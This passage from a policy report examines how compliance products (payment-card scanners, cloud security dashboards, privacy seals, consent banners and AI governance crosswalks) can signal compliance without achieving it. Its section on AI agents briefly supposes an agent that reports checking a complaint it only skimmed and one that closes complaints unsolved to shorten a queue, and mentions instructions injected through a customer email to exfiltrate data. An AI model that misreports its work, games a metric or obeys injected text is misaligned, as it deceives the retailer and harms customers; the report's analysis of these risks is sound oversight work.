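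The study's data allow a comparison between the flaws that the test shop had to fix after scans and the flaws on real sites, though the study does not make it. The table below gives nine examples.

| Flaw | Certified versions of the test shop without it, out of 6 | Real sites with it |
|---|---|---|
| Default database password | 6 | 0% |
| Folders that any visitor can browse | 6 | 0% |
| Risky debugging feature (HTTP TRACE) left on | 6 | 4% |
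| Expired security certificate | 5 | 1% |
| Database open to the internet | 2 | 5% |
| Security certificate for the wrong site name | 1 | 3% |
| Server details exposed | 1 | 21% |
| No integrity check on scripts from other sites | 1 | 63% |
| Sensitive data sent unencrypted | 0 | 14% |

Among the flaws that should fail a shop, those removed from at least five of the six certified versions appeared on 0 to 4 per cent of real sites, while those removed from two or fewer appeared on 3 to 63 per cent. This is what one would expect if shops fix only the flaws that make them fail a scan.

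This is only a correlation, and there are other possible explanations. Modern server software may lack some of the rarer flaws, and scanners may concentrate on problems that are easy to fix. Nobody compared the same shops before and after they began buying scans. If the scans did cause the difference, they also did some good, because few real sites had the disqualifying flaws that had been removed from at least five of the six certified versions.

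The Council at least has the power to improve the scanners. When Rahaman and colleagues shared their results with the Council, it passed them to the companies that run its approval tests. It also told the researchers that it regularly changes those tests so that scanners cannot learn the answers, and that it warns or removes scanners after customer complaints.

### What full compliance leaves out

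Even a perfect scanner would not fix gaps in the standard itself. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three American standards line by line to find what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed them exactly. The standards were PCI DSS for card payments, the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, and a security standard for the electricity grid. The researchers found 148 problems, including vague requirements, outdated technology and poorly defined deadlines.

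Four outside experts reviewed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. Stevens and colleagues prioritized the most serious problems when choosing the 49, so the experts might have rejected a larger share of the rest.

PCI DSS protects only the part of a company's network that holds card data. Certification also reflects compliance only at the time of the audit. Auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and a breach that November exposed 40 million payment cards.

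All four experts had seen auditors use these standards as line-by-line checklists. NIST insists that compliance programmes were never meant to be used this way, much as it says its AI framework is not a checklist. One organisation in the study had assigned a tenth of its workforce to compliance alone, which shows how much effort a checklist can absorb, but not what those employees would otherwise have done.

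*Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) studied organisations that add their own security measures to fill gaps they see in mandatory standards. This is evidence against a strong version of the narrowing claim, in which companies stop thinking about any risk that is missing from a checklist.

### Where security products cluster

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is the closest parallel to the AI framework. NIST wrote both, both are voluntary for companies, and both consist of outcomes. The cybersecurity framework grew out of a 2013 executive order on critical infrastructure, and a 2017 order required federal agencies to use it. Version 1.1 has five functions:

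- **Identify:** know what systems, data and risks the organisation has.
- **Protect:** put safeguards in place.
- **Detect:** notice attacks.
- **Respond:** contain an attack and tell those who need to know.
- **Recover:** restore what the attack damaged.

Vendors soon offered to help organisations apply the NIST framework. In a guide to using its products with the framework, Google Cloud (2020) writes that choosing technologies and cloud providers that can meet the framework's outcomes is "key to effectively leveraging" it. Google Cloud also acknowledges that the framework does not replace an organisation's own risk management.

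Sounil Yu, a former security executive at Bank of America, developed the Cyber Defense Matrix to make sense of the crowded market for security products. The matrix is a grid with the NIST framework's five functions across the top and five kinds of asset down the side: devices, applications, networks, data and users. Each product goes in the cell that describes what it does. Encryption software, for example, goes where Protect meets data, and a tool that spots unusual logins goes where Detect meets users.

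Products tend to fill the Identify, Protect and Detect columns and leave Recover fairly empty. Yu offers an explanation in a scale along the bottom of the grid, which shows dependence on technology falling steadily from Identify to Recover as dependence on people rises. Software can block a suspicious connection in a fraction of a second, but after a serious breach people have to decide whether to shut down a factory, what to tell customers and which systems to restore first.

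Where a cell in the matrix is empty, companies may still do the work themselves or keep a specialist firm on call. A manager who judges a security programme by the products the company has bought would miss much of this work.

### Google Cloud's mapping, counted

Google's Compliance Manager, whose mapping of the generative AI risks covers little besides data privacy, also maps version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework. The table below counts the settings Google Cloud lists for each function. A setting counts each time it appears, and the totals include 34 matches to whole categories rather than single outcomes.

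| Function | Outcomes in the framework | Outcomes Google lists | Listed outcomes with a setting | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | 29 | 10 | 6 | 38 |
| Protect | 39 | 25 | 18 | 267 |
| Detect | 18 | 15 | 12 | 154 |
| Respond | 16 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Recover | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 58 | 37 | 468 |

Respond and Recover contain a fifth of the framework's outcomes but only 2 per cent of the settings, while Protect has 57 per cent of the settings. This is similar to the pattern in Yu's matrix, except that Identify has few settings here, perhaps because many of its outcomes concern policies, suppliers and legal duties. Of Detect's 154 settings, 38 are for anomalies and events, 108 for continuous monitoring and 8 for detection processes. More than half of the monitoring settings block network access instead of looking for attacks.

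Google also leaves 50 outcomes off its list, including all five on staff awareness and training. A customer who looks only at the dashboard would not see a blank row for these.

The number of settings says little about how well they achieve an outcome. Some of the matches are odd.

| Outcome | Settings | What the settings do |
|---|---|---|
| Data in transit is protected | 24 | Three require encrypted connections; most of the others block network access |
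| Alerts are investigated | 9 | All concern logging, and five of them turn a logging option off |
| Vulnerability scans are performed | 8 | None runs a vulnerability scan |
| Data is destroyed according to policy | 4 | One keeps old versions of stored files |
| Protections against data leaks are in place | 0 | |

Two of the 24 settings Google lists for data in transit actually encrypt stored data. Blocking access to insecure services can help, but the same blocking rules also appear under several other outcomes. A long list may therefore reflect how easily such rules can be reused more than how thoroughly Google has covered the outcome.

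Investigating alerts depends on people, but the dashboard measures this outcome by nine settings. Five are logging options, and turning them off may be sensible because most of them record performance statistics. The other four produce records that an investigator could use. But a company could set all nine as Google recommends without anyone ever reading an alert, and the dashboard would show the outcome as met.

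Other gaps in the mapping exist even though Google has relevant products. The mapping includes a setting that turns on vulnerability scanning, but not beside the outcome on vulnerability scans. Google also sells tools that find sensitive data, so it could presumably have put something beside the outcome on data leaks. The zero for Recover is slightly unfair because NIST places backups under Protect, where Google has settings for automatic database backups.

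The pattern depends partly on whether a vendor maps products or individual settings. Google's 2020 guide maps whole products and services, and it has a section for every category under Respond and Recover. Google had almost nothing to list for these functions when it had to name settings that software can test. The AI framework also has many outcomes with few or no matching settings, so a dashboard of settings for it would probably have similar gaps even if the vendor tried hard to cover everything.

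### Attack catalogues and coverage percentages

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods used by real attackers. It groups them by purpose, such as getting into a network, stealing passwords or sending data out. Each group lists techniques, many of which have more specific variants. Defenders use ATT&CK to describe attacks in a common language and to plan tests.

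ATT&CK's grid layout makes it easy to use as a checklist, although MITRE did not design it as one. A vendor can colour in each technique its product detects and advertise the coloured share. This gives buyers a percentage for comparing products, much like EPC Group's 47 of 72 for the AI framework.

*How Does Endpoint Detection Use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud et al., 2024) examines whether these percentages mean anything. It studies the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and of Sigma, a free collection that security staff write together. Each rule has a label for the ATT&CK technique it is supposed to detect.

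They found that many techniques cannot realistically become detection rules. For example, an attacker who researches a company on social media leaves no trace on the company's computers. An honest vendor therefore cannot score 100 per cent, and a low score may partly reflect techniques that no such product could detect.

Virkud and colleagues also looked at 37 threats for which at least two of the products had rules. The products did not consistently give the same threat the same technique label. Two products that detect the same malicious program could therefore get credit for different techniques. Products credited with the same technique could also be detecting different attacks.

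The error could be large. Suppose a catalogue has 100 techniques with ten variants each, and a product has one rule per technique that detects a single variant. The vendor could claim 100 per cent coverage while detecting only 10 per cent of the variants. Partial matches in a crosswalk cause the same problem.

Counting techniques also gives a rare method the same weight as one that attackers use every day. A security team trying to raise its percentage might write a rule for an obscure technique that has none, instead of improving a weak rule for a common one. Virkud and colleagues studied the rules rather than security teams, so they do not show how often this happens.

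The same could soon happen with AI. MITRE has a sister catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems, and NIST already cites it in guidance on AI security. If a vendor claimed to cover most of ATLAS, its coverage score would reflect only attacks, and not other failures such as an AI system giving bad medical advice when no one has attacked it.

### Whether basic controls reduce losses

The best reply to these criticisms is that incomplete tools can still prevent a great deal of harm. Most cyberattacks are simple. Attackers often use known flaws, stolen passwords and careless settings, which software handles fairly well. If the risks that products cover also cause most of the losses, a company may be right to concentrate on them.

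Insurers and brokers have some evidence, because they know what customers say about their security and which of them later make a claim. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, compared the two in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023). Organisations that hardened their systems, for example by switching off unneeded features and tightening settings, were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that did not.

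Multi-factor authentication had a much smaller effect. Marsh McLennan concluded that it works only when an organisation uses it for all remote access, all administrator accounts and all important data. A company that used it for only one of these might truthfully tick a box for multi-factor authentication and get little benefit. Buyers of AI tools therefore have reason to ask how much of the company a control covers, as well as whether it exists.

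Since 2014, the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme has offered organisations a certificate for five basic security measures: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, access controls and malware protection. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers questions about itself and an assessor reviews the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also runs technical tests.

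The government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. This does not show that the certificate prevented 92 per cent of attacks, because organisations that choose to get certified may already have careful managers, competent technical staff and good backups, and may differ in size and industry from those that do not. Similar doubts apply to Marsh McLennan's comparison, which relies on companies' own descriptions of their security.

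Some evidence does not depend on who chose to get certified. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such et al., 2019) assessed the five controls against known flaws that attackers can exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and concluded that the controls work well against such attacks. The controls therefore plausibly account for a good part of the difference in claims, though it is still unclear how much. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar organisations before and after certification, or offer the certificate to a random selection of applicants first.

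The scheme is deliberately narrow. It doesn't require companies to tell customers about a breach, and it isn't meant to stop a skilled attacker who has months to spend on one target. It still appears useful, partly because the government describes it as a basic level of protection, and a narrow standard does more harm when buyers think it is complete.

### Bringing AI into the cybersecurity framework

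NIST is drafting guidance that would bring AI into existing cybersecurity programmes. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) go through all 106 outcomes of version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework and suggest what AI changes. They consider three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. They give each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each area, based on expert judgement. NIST published the draft in December 2025 and held working sessions on it in April and May 2026. It is still reviewing comments, according to its *Cyber AI Profile*.

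This approach makes sense partly because many companies already have a security team, a budget and regular reports to directors, and they could add AI to these more quickly than they could build a separate programme. The draft by Megas and colleagues also sets out many practical steps, such as telling users about an AI system's limits, explaining how to recognise its mistakes, and having people check the output of defensive AI tools.

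The NIST profile covers only cybersecurity. One of its examples of an AI system to secure is an insurer's tool for setting premiums. Under the profile, the insurer would protect the tool's data, watch for tampering and prepare for an attack. It could do all of this well and still charge some customers unfairly, because unfair pricing is not a security failure. NIST says the profile is not meant to replace existing frameworks, so the insurer would still need the AI Risk Management Framework or something like it to address fairness.

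A company might not take that second step. If its directors ask who is responsible for AI risk and the security team produces a completed Cyber AI Profile, the question may seem settled. The choice of framework would have caused this narrowing before any vendor had mapped a product to it. NIST has not finished the profile, so we don't yet know whether companies will use it this way.

The draft already cites a vendor for many of its outcomes. Its references include numbered controls from the Databricks AI Security Framework, published by Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform. They also include material from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, MITRE and OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. NIST states that naming commercial products or materials does not mean it endorses them, and a vendor with many AI customers may know a lot about securing AI. But readers who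 follow the references will learn about some of the outcomes from a vendor. The references do not yet include the AI Risk Management Framework, because NIST is revising it and plans to add it later.

Megas and colleagues also suggest using AI for compliance itself, to summarise legal requirements, find similar concepts in different documents, and detect and correct violations in real time. They give this the highest priority among defensive uses of AI, but note that people will still have to oversee legal compliance. Such tools could produce many more crosswalks.

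The card-payment data suggest that companies may fix what a tool fails them for and leave problems it doesn't check. The same probably applies to AI.

The evidence that basic controls reduce losses is harder to apply to AI. A company that suffers a ransomware attack usually knows about it, and its insurer may have to pay. After enough claims, insurers can work out which controls help. Unfair rejections by AI systems rarely lead to claims, so insurers would have no comparable data on them. There could in time be evidence that AI security tools reduce losses, as there is for firewalls and software updates, but it would not show whether the tools address the AI risks that do the most harm.

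AI governance also lacks an equivalent of the PCI Council. NIST reviews the crosswalks it lists, but nobody tests whether the products in a vendor's own table do what the table implies, or removes a vendor whose table is misleading. The scanners performed poorly even with the Council supervising them, so there is little reason to expect AI product mappings to do better without a supervisor.

Researchers could still borrow the method that exposed the scanners' flaws. They could build a hiring system that leaks personal data, rejects qualified women and has nobody with the authority to switch it off. They could then buy several AI governance platforms, do only what each one requires, and record which of the three problems remain once its dashboard marks every check as passed.

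## Privacy: trust seals, consent banners and compliance software

Companies have bought products to demonstrate good privacy practices since the late 1990s, and researchers have tested some of them on a large scale. The products include trust seals, which websites display as a mark of good conduct; consent banners, which websites use to ask visitors for permission to track them; and software for managing a company's privacy records and requests.

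### Trust seals

TRUSTe, originally a non-profit, licensed a privacy seal to websites that met its rules, charging them up to $7,999 a year. Several of its founding companies preferred private certification to the threat of regulation. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, endorsed seals as an alternative to a comprehensive online privacy law.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) compared the safety of certified and uncertified sites among about half a million popular ones. The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up at each site with a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the site's downloads on an isolated virtual computer and checked for spyware.

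| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A gap remained when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, so the complexity of the certified sites does not explain it.

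His explanation is adverse selection, in which the people keenest to buy something are the ones the seller should worry about most. Suppose there are 900 honest sites and 100 dishonest ones. Most honest sites see little need for a seal, so only 5 per cent apply. Dishonest sites have more need to look respectable, so 20 per cent apply. If the certifier accepts everyone, 45 honest and 20 dishonest sites get the seal. About 31 per cent of the sites with a seal are then dishonest, compared with 9 per cent of those without. The certifier would have to reject more than three quarters of the dishonest applicants before sites with a seal were more likely to be honest than sites without one.

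BBBOnline, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, checked applicants more thoroughly. Its members look better in the table, but with only three untrustworthy sites among them, the difference is not statistically significant. The programme issued just 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

Edelman served on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as spyware and the volume of email. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion when an early version appeared, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. TRUSTe could have applied its rules faithfully and still certified sites that most people would want to avoid. Maxmoolah, a TRUSTe member, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share visitors' email addresses, and an address given to the site in a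 test received 485 emails a week.

In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe over charges that it had skipped promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It paid $200,000 and accepted new reporting duties for its work under the federal children's privacy law. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March.

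### How consent became a stored signal

TRUSTe renamed itself TrustArc in 2017 and went on to sell consent banners. Demand for the banners grew after May 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Under EU law, a website needs a visitor's consent before it places advertising cookies, and that consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

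Most website owners had no means of collecting such consent and passing it to hundreds of advertising companies. Consent management platforms do this for them by checking whether the visitor's browser already holds a choice, showing a pop-up if it doesn't, recording the click, and making the answer available to advertisers. In April 2018, IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, published a common format for the answer, the Transparency and Consent Framework. It uses a string of characters that lists the advertisers and purposes the visitor has agreed to and identifies the platform that collected the answer.

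An advertiser's computer can read this string instantly, but a positive string looks the same whether the visitor weighed the options, clicked the only button on the screen or never saw the banner. The legal condition depends on how the visitor came to agree, which the string doesn't record.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent banners from five leading vendors on 680 of the 10,000 most popular UK websites. Only 11.8 per cent of the sites met three basic legal requirements: an explicit act of consent, rejection as easy as acceptance, and no boxes ticked in advance. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the site as consent.

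They also ran an experiment with 40 people in the United States, using a browser extension that showed them different pop-ups during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants stayed on the first screen in 93 per cent of their interactions. The sample was small and mostly students, but later experiments by other researchers found increases of 13 to 30 points.

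Some banners recorded consent that visitors had not given. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) compared the consent strings stored on 1,426 European websites that used IAB Europe's format with what visitors had done. On 141 of them, the string recorded consent before the visitor had made a choice. The researchers examined 560 sites more closely and found at least one suspected violation on 54 per cent of them. On 27 of the 560, the software stored full consent after the visitor had refused.

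A false answer could also spread to other websites, because IAB Europe's format allowed platforms to save a visitor's answer in a cookie that those sites could read. Matte and colleagues found 20 sites that recorded consent in this shared cookie after the visitor had refused.

Refusing didn't even reduce tracking to where it had been before the visitor answered.

| When the researchers measured | Average requests to tracking companies per site |
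|---|---|
| Before answering the banner | 22.5 |
| After refusing | 28.8 |
| After accepting | 39.6 |

Matte and colleagues suspect that some advertising scripts load once a user answers the consent banner, whether the user accepts or refuses. Refusing still led to a different result from accepting, so the banners had some effect.

### Whether vendors or regulators changed the banners

Banners have improved since then, but two large studies disagree about why. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) covered 254,148 websites in 31 countries and found that 15 per cent of banners were minimally compliant. The choice of vendor explained 18 per cent of the variation in compliance, while guidance from regulators explained 0.8 per cent. A history of fines had no measurable effect, although the researchers caution that their data on fines were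 incomplete.

Compliance varied widely between vendors. Shopify offers a banner with its online shops, and 65 per cent of its customers had a minimally compliant one, compared with 41 per cent for OneTrust, 17 per cent for Usercentrics and 8 per cent for CookieYes. Compliance was at least slightly better with each of the most widely used vendors than with banners that website owners had apparently built themselves. Even a mediocre product may therefore have improved on what many owners would have done alone.

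*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived web pages to follow 2,479 European sites that had a banner throughout the period from 2018 to 2024. The share with both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.94 to 30.66 per cent. Banners with and without a commercial vendor improved at similar times, and no major vendor's customers all became compliant together. The researchers therefore attribute the improvement to website owners responding to regulators, and conclude that vendors contributed little. Banners also tended to be better in countries whose regulators had published guidance or pursued more cases. The researchers credit some of the improvement to enforcement by the French regulator, where one of them works.

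These results are compatible, because a vendor's default settings could explain why two websites differ today, while pressure from regulators explains why both are better than they were in 2018. Neither study could assign vendors to websites at random, so some of the difference between websites may arise because companies that care about privacy choose stricter products.

A campaign by noyb, a privacy group, shows how the two influences can combine. In 2021, noyb contacted the owners of 500 websites that used OneTrust before filing formal complaints, and by August 42 per cent had fixed the problems. The same product could evidently produce a better banner. Dimova and colleagues found that the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33 per cent in March 2021 to 47 per cent in December 2022.

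A reject button also doesn't ensure that users can easily withdraw consent later. *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues, 2024) found that about a fifth of 200 leading sites made withdrawal difficult.

California law requires many companies to let people opt out of the sale or sharing of their data. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular websites from California in late 2025 and tried to opt out through browser settings, consent platforms and the industry's own signals. In their data, 82.7 per cent of advertisers never received either of the two industry strings that carry the choice. Some could still have received the browser's separate opt-out signal, but no opt-out method greatly reduced the amount of advertising material that loaded. Loading an advertisement does not prove that a company sold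 someone's data, so the study cannot show how many advertisers broke the law, but it suggests that a correctly stored refusal often has little effect.

### When regulators rejected the product

In February 2022, the Belgian data protection authority ruled against IAB Europe, and so against the design that hundreds of companies shared. Harbottle & Lewis' *Joint Controllers, TC Strings, and OpenRTB* lists the failures the authority found, including poor information for users and no way to prevent manipulation of the consent signals. IAB Europe appealed, disputing that the consent string was personal data and that it shared responsibility for the string.

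The Belgian court first asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance, which it received in March 2024 (DLA Piper, 2025). In May 2025, the Belgian court annulled the original decision because of procedural errors but endorsed the regulator's reasoning and confirmed a €250,000 fine, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). IAB Europe is jointly responsible for the strings, but not for what advertisers later do with people's data. IAB Europe (2025) welcomed the ruling, emphasising the annulment and this limit on its responsibility.

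The judgment came more than three years after the first decision and applies to version 2.0 of the framework. The industry had already moved to version 2.2, over which the court said it had no jurisdiction, according to Lewis Silkin (2025).

Regulators have also fined individual companies. France fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million, partly because it kept tracking people after they refused, according to CMSWire. In May 2025, California's privacy agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178. The retailer's opt-out tool did not work properly, and the agency said the company had "deferred to third-party privacy management tools" without checking them, Inside Privacy reports.

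Michael Macko, the California privacy agency's head of enforcement, said that "using a consent management platform doesn't get you off the hook for compliance", according to Privacy Daily's *Menswear Retailer Fine Shows Calif Privacy Agency Looking Beyond Surface Compliance* (2025). The agency had taken action against Honda less than two months earlier. These cases suggest that a regulator with legal powers will look at whether a product works, even if its product mapping might impress a customer.

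### Ari Waldman and the engineers

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the law professor Ari Waldman studied how companies came to rely on such tools, drawing on interviews with people in the privacy business and material from vendors. He describes how a company's privacy officers pass legal duties to colleagues, outside lawyers and software vendors. A vendor's engineers then decide which duties the product will cover and what a customer must do to complete them. In *Outsourcing Privacy* (2021), he argues that these engineers in effect decide what the law requires.

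Article 30 of the GDPR requires many organisations to keep records of how they use personal data, and these records fit easily into a database. Article 25 requires them to build data protection into the design of their products. An engineer can turn this second duty into a form with a box for "design review completed", but a company could fill it in without changing the product. Managers who know the law only through the software may think that completing the form is all Article 25 requires.

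Waldman builds on Lauren Edelman's theory that courts come to accept the compliance routines companies invent. His interviews give a plausible account of how this happens in privacy, with detail that a survey of websites could not provide. But he did not interview a random sample of the industry, or compare how personal data was treated at similar companies with and without the software. So the interviews cannot show how often vendors narrow the law's meaning, or whether companies would have interpreted it more broadly without vendors.

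Companies also have good practical reasons to use the software. When someone asks a large retailer for their data, it may be spread across the order system, email lists, customer service records and loyalty scheme. Under the GDPR, the retailer normally has a month to find everything and reply. In 2020, Gartner reported that two thirds of organisations in a survey took at least two weeks to answer a request, and that handling one by hand cost about $1,400.

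Software can search all these systems at once, track the deadline and send a deletion order to each database. This benefits people, because a right to deletion is worth little if the company cannot find their data. The software also makes it easier to keep the records that Article 30 requires, which regulators can inspect. The Gartner figures reflect why companies wanted automation, but they don't measure how well it worked. No published study appears to compare how completely companies answered requests before and after they bought the software.

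The Todd Snyder case supports Waldman's account of how companies behave, because the retailer relied on a tool it did not understand. But it counts against a strong version of his argument, in which vendors' engineers settle what the law requires, because the agency applied its own reading and fined the retailer. Vendors probably have more influence over the many companies that no regulator investigates.

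### The NIST Privacy Framework

NIST published a voluntary Privacy Framework in January 2020. It has the same structure as the AI framework and lists 100 outcomes under five functions. The table's comments on software are this report's own analysis.

| Function | Outcomes | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | 21 | Inventory systems and data; people still have to judge the risks |
| Govern | 20 | Store policies and training records |
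| Control | 19 | Find, change, move and delete data |
| Communicate | 10 | Send notices and record people's preferences |
| Protect | 30 | Control access, encrypt data and manage backups |

The Protect function largely repeats outcomes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so a vendor could cover much of it with security products it already sells. NIST's crosswalks match the Privacy Framework to the Cybersecurity Framework and to the agency's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Law firms and consultancies have contributed others, including some for the GDPR and California's privacy law. A company can use these crosswalks to see where its duties overlap, but not to check whether a product fulfils those duties.

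NIST distinguished privacy from security, using the example of a smart electricity meter that can record a household's power use in enough detail to reveal what people do at home. Even if nobody steals the data and the meter works exactly as intended, with perfect encryption and a lawful contract, it can still harm people by making them feel watched in their own homes.

No security product would flag that meter. Under the framework, the electricity company should identify such problems and decide how to respond, perhaps by collecting readings once a day instead of every few minutes. A privacy platform could store the assessment and remind someone to review it. But somebody has to notice the problem, and the company has to give up data it might have found useful.

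It is unclear whether companies neglected such harms because they lacked products for them. No published study appears to count what vendors' mappings of the Privacy Framework cover, or to follow what adopters did about lawful but harmful uses of data. Research on consent offers a hint, as Nouwens and colleagues (2025) note that even regulators have been accused of prioritizing the design of banners over the legality of the tracking behind them. If the accusation is fair, a product drew attention to the part of the problem it made visible. But banners are also easy for the public to see and complain about, and advertisers had strong reasons to keep tracking people whatever software existed.

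### What AI governance lacks

Privacy regulators could reject a vendor's interpretation because they could compare it with a law. When a consent banner had no reject button, the French regulator could cite the GDPR and fine the website. A company that interprets Manage 1.1 of NIST's AI framework as an instruction to store meeting minutes breaks no NIST rule, and NIST cannot order it to adopt a better interpretation. A court could consider the question under the Texas law that refers to NIST's Generative AI Profile, but only if a company used the defence in that law.

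The FTC can use deception law even without a comprehensive privacy law. It acted against TRUSTe because the company had promised annual checks and allegedly failed to carry them out. The agency could bring a similar case against a vendor that lied about testing its AI controls. It would have much more trouble with a vendor that accurately reported a setting for 47 of 72 outcomes and let customers assume the settings achieved those outcomes.

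Outsiders can also check privacy products more easily than work done under the AI framework, most of which happens inside companies. Anyone can visit a website, refuse consent and record what happens next. Matte and colleagues did this on 508 sites, much as other researchers tested the scanners that certify online shops for card payments. But a researcher can't tell from a company's website whether its executives considered stopping a harmful system, or whether its risk register contains only the risks its software suggested.

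## What mapped products cover when AI systems act on their own

An AI agent uses tools to take actions such as sending emails, running code or paying invoices, with little human supervision. Companies can buy products that limit what their agents may do and record what the agents did. These products work best when an agent has more access than it needs or an attacker has tricked it, and help much less when an agent does the wrong thing with access it is supposed to have.

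### What a deployer's product can observe

Suppose a retailer has an agent that answers complaints and issues refunds. The table below is this report's own and divides the agent's risks by what a product in the retailer's systems could observe.

| Risk | Example | What a product can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | The agent can refund any amount but never needs more than $50 | The permission, and the policy it exceeds |
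| Stolen credentials | A thief uses the agent's password from another country | The unusual login |
| Injected instructions | A customer's email hides a command to send out the customer list | Often the suspicious text, and the attempt to send the list |
| Missing logs | Refunds leave no record | The logging option that is switched off |
| Wrong aim | The agent closes complaints without solving them, because the retailer judges it by the length of the queue | Ordinary, permitted closures |
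| Quietly poor work | The agent skims a long complaint and reports that it checked everything | A reply that looks normal |
| Failures among several agents | Each agent leaves the fraud check to another | What each agent did, but not the missing check |
| Harm to outsiders | The agent wrongly reports a customer to a fraud database | The outgoing message, but not whether it is true |

Software can find excess permissions and missing logs by comparing settings with rules, and it can look for signs of theft in logins and of injection in text. But an agent with the wrong aim may break no rule. The retailer's agent is supposed to close complaints, so the retailer would have to call some customers to find out that the agent hadn't helped them.

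Some products learn how an agent normally behaves and flag changes. This could catch an agent that suddenly closes twice as many complaints. But if the agent has closed complaints at that higher rate since its first day, the product will treat the rate as normal.

### Google Cloud's controls for its agent platform

Google Cloud publishes a list of recommended controls for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, where customers build and run AI models and agents. Google Cloud chose these controls itself rather than mapping them to NIST's outcomes. In April 2026 the list had 29 entries, one of them a duplicate. The other 28 fall into six groups.

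| What the controls concern | Number |
|---|---|
| Encryption with keys that the customer manages | 12 |
| Security of the notebooks in which developers write and run code | 12 |
| Audit logging | 1 |
| A filter for prompts and responses (Model Armor) | 1 |
| Labels for agents | 1 |
| Where to keep copies of passwords and other secrets | 1 |

The encryption controls protect against someone who copies stored files but lacks the key. An agent with permission to read customer records can still read them, so these controls do almost nothing about a hijacked or misaligned agent. In an emergency the customer could revoke a key, but that would also cut off everything else that uses the data. There are 12 of these controls mainly because Google Cloud lists the same option separately for datasets, models, training pipelines and so on.

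The notebook controls include blocking internet access and administrator rights. They could help contain an agent that runs inside a notebook, but they don't limit agents elsewhere on the platform. Only the control on labels mentions agents, and labels could help a company keep an inventory. No control on the list limits which tools an agent may use or checks whether it did its job properly.

There are innocent reasons for this. Many customers use the platform to train ordinary models, and Google Cloud may offer controls on agents' permissions elsewhere. But when a customer turns on the AI Protection feature, the results for this list automatically appear on the "Agent Platform Security dashboard". A manager who sees that every check has passed could easily conclude that the company's agents are under control.

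### Data443's crosswalk

The security company Data443 sells Vaikora, a product much more specific to agents. Vaikora sits between an agent and the systems it uses, and checks each action against the customer's policy before it goes ahead. Data443's *Mapping AI Controls to NIST AI RMF and ISO 42001* matches Vaikora's features to both documents and highlights 25 rows.

| Label | Data443's meaning | NIST rows | ISO/IEC 42001 rows | Total |
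|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Vaikora is the main control and produces the evidence | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Partial | Vaikora supplies one part of the answer | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Reference | Vaikora's evidence supports a control that the customer runs | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Data443 labels 68 per cent of the rows "full". It defines the label by who owns the control, not by whether the product achieves the whole outcome. Readers could easily miss this, especially if they know crosswalks where the label describes how much of the outcome a control covers.

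The table below compares six of the rows with what NIST asks for.

| Outcome | What NIST asks for | What Data443 offers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.1 | Understand, manage and document legal requirements | Six ready-made policies, including ones for health privacy and the GDPR | Full |
| Govern 2.1 | Document roles and make them clear | Named owners for policies in the software | Partial |
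| Govern 4.1 | Foster critical thinking and a safety-first mindset | Nothing; the customer keeps training records | Reference |
| Measure 2.7 | Evaluate security and resilience | Attack detection, blocking, and a backup if an AI provider fails | Full |
| Measure 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias | A log for reconstructing incidents | Full |
| Manage 1.1 | Decide whether the system should go ahead | Dashboards of risk scores | Full |

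The match for Measure 2.7 is the best of the six, because detecting and blocking attacks makes a system more secure. The customer still has to test how well the detection works. For Govern 1.1, as with EPC Group's match, someone still has to know which laws apply.

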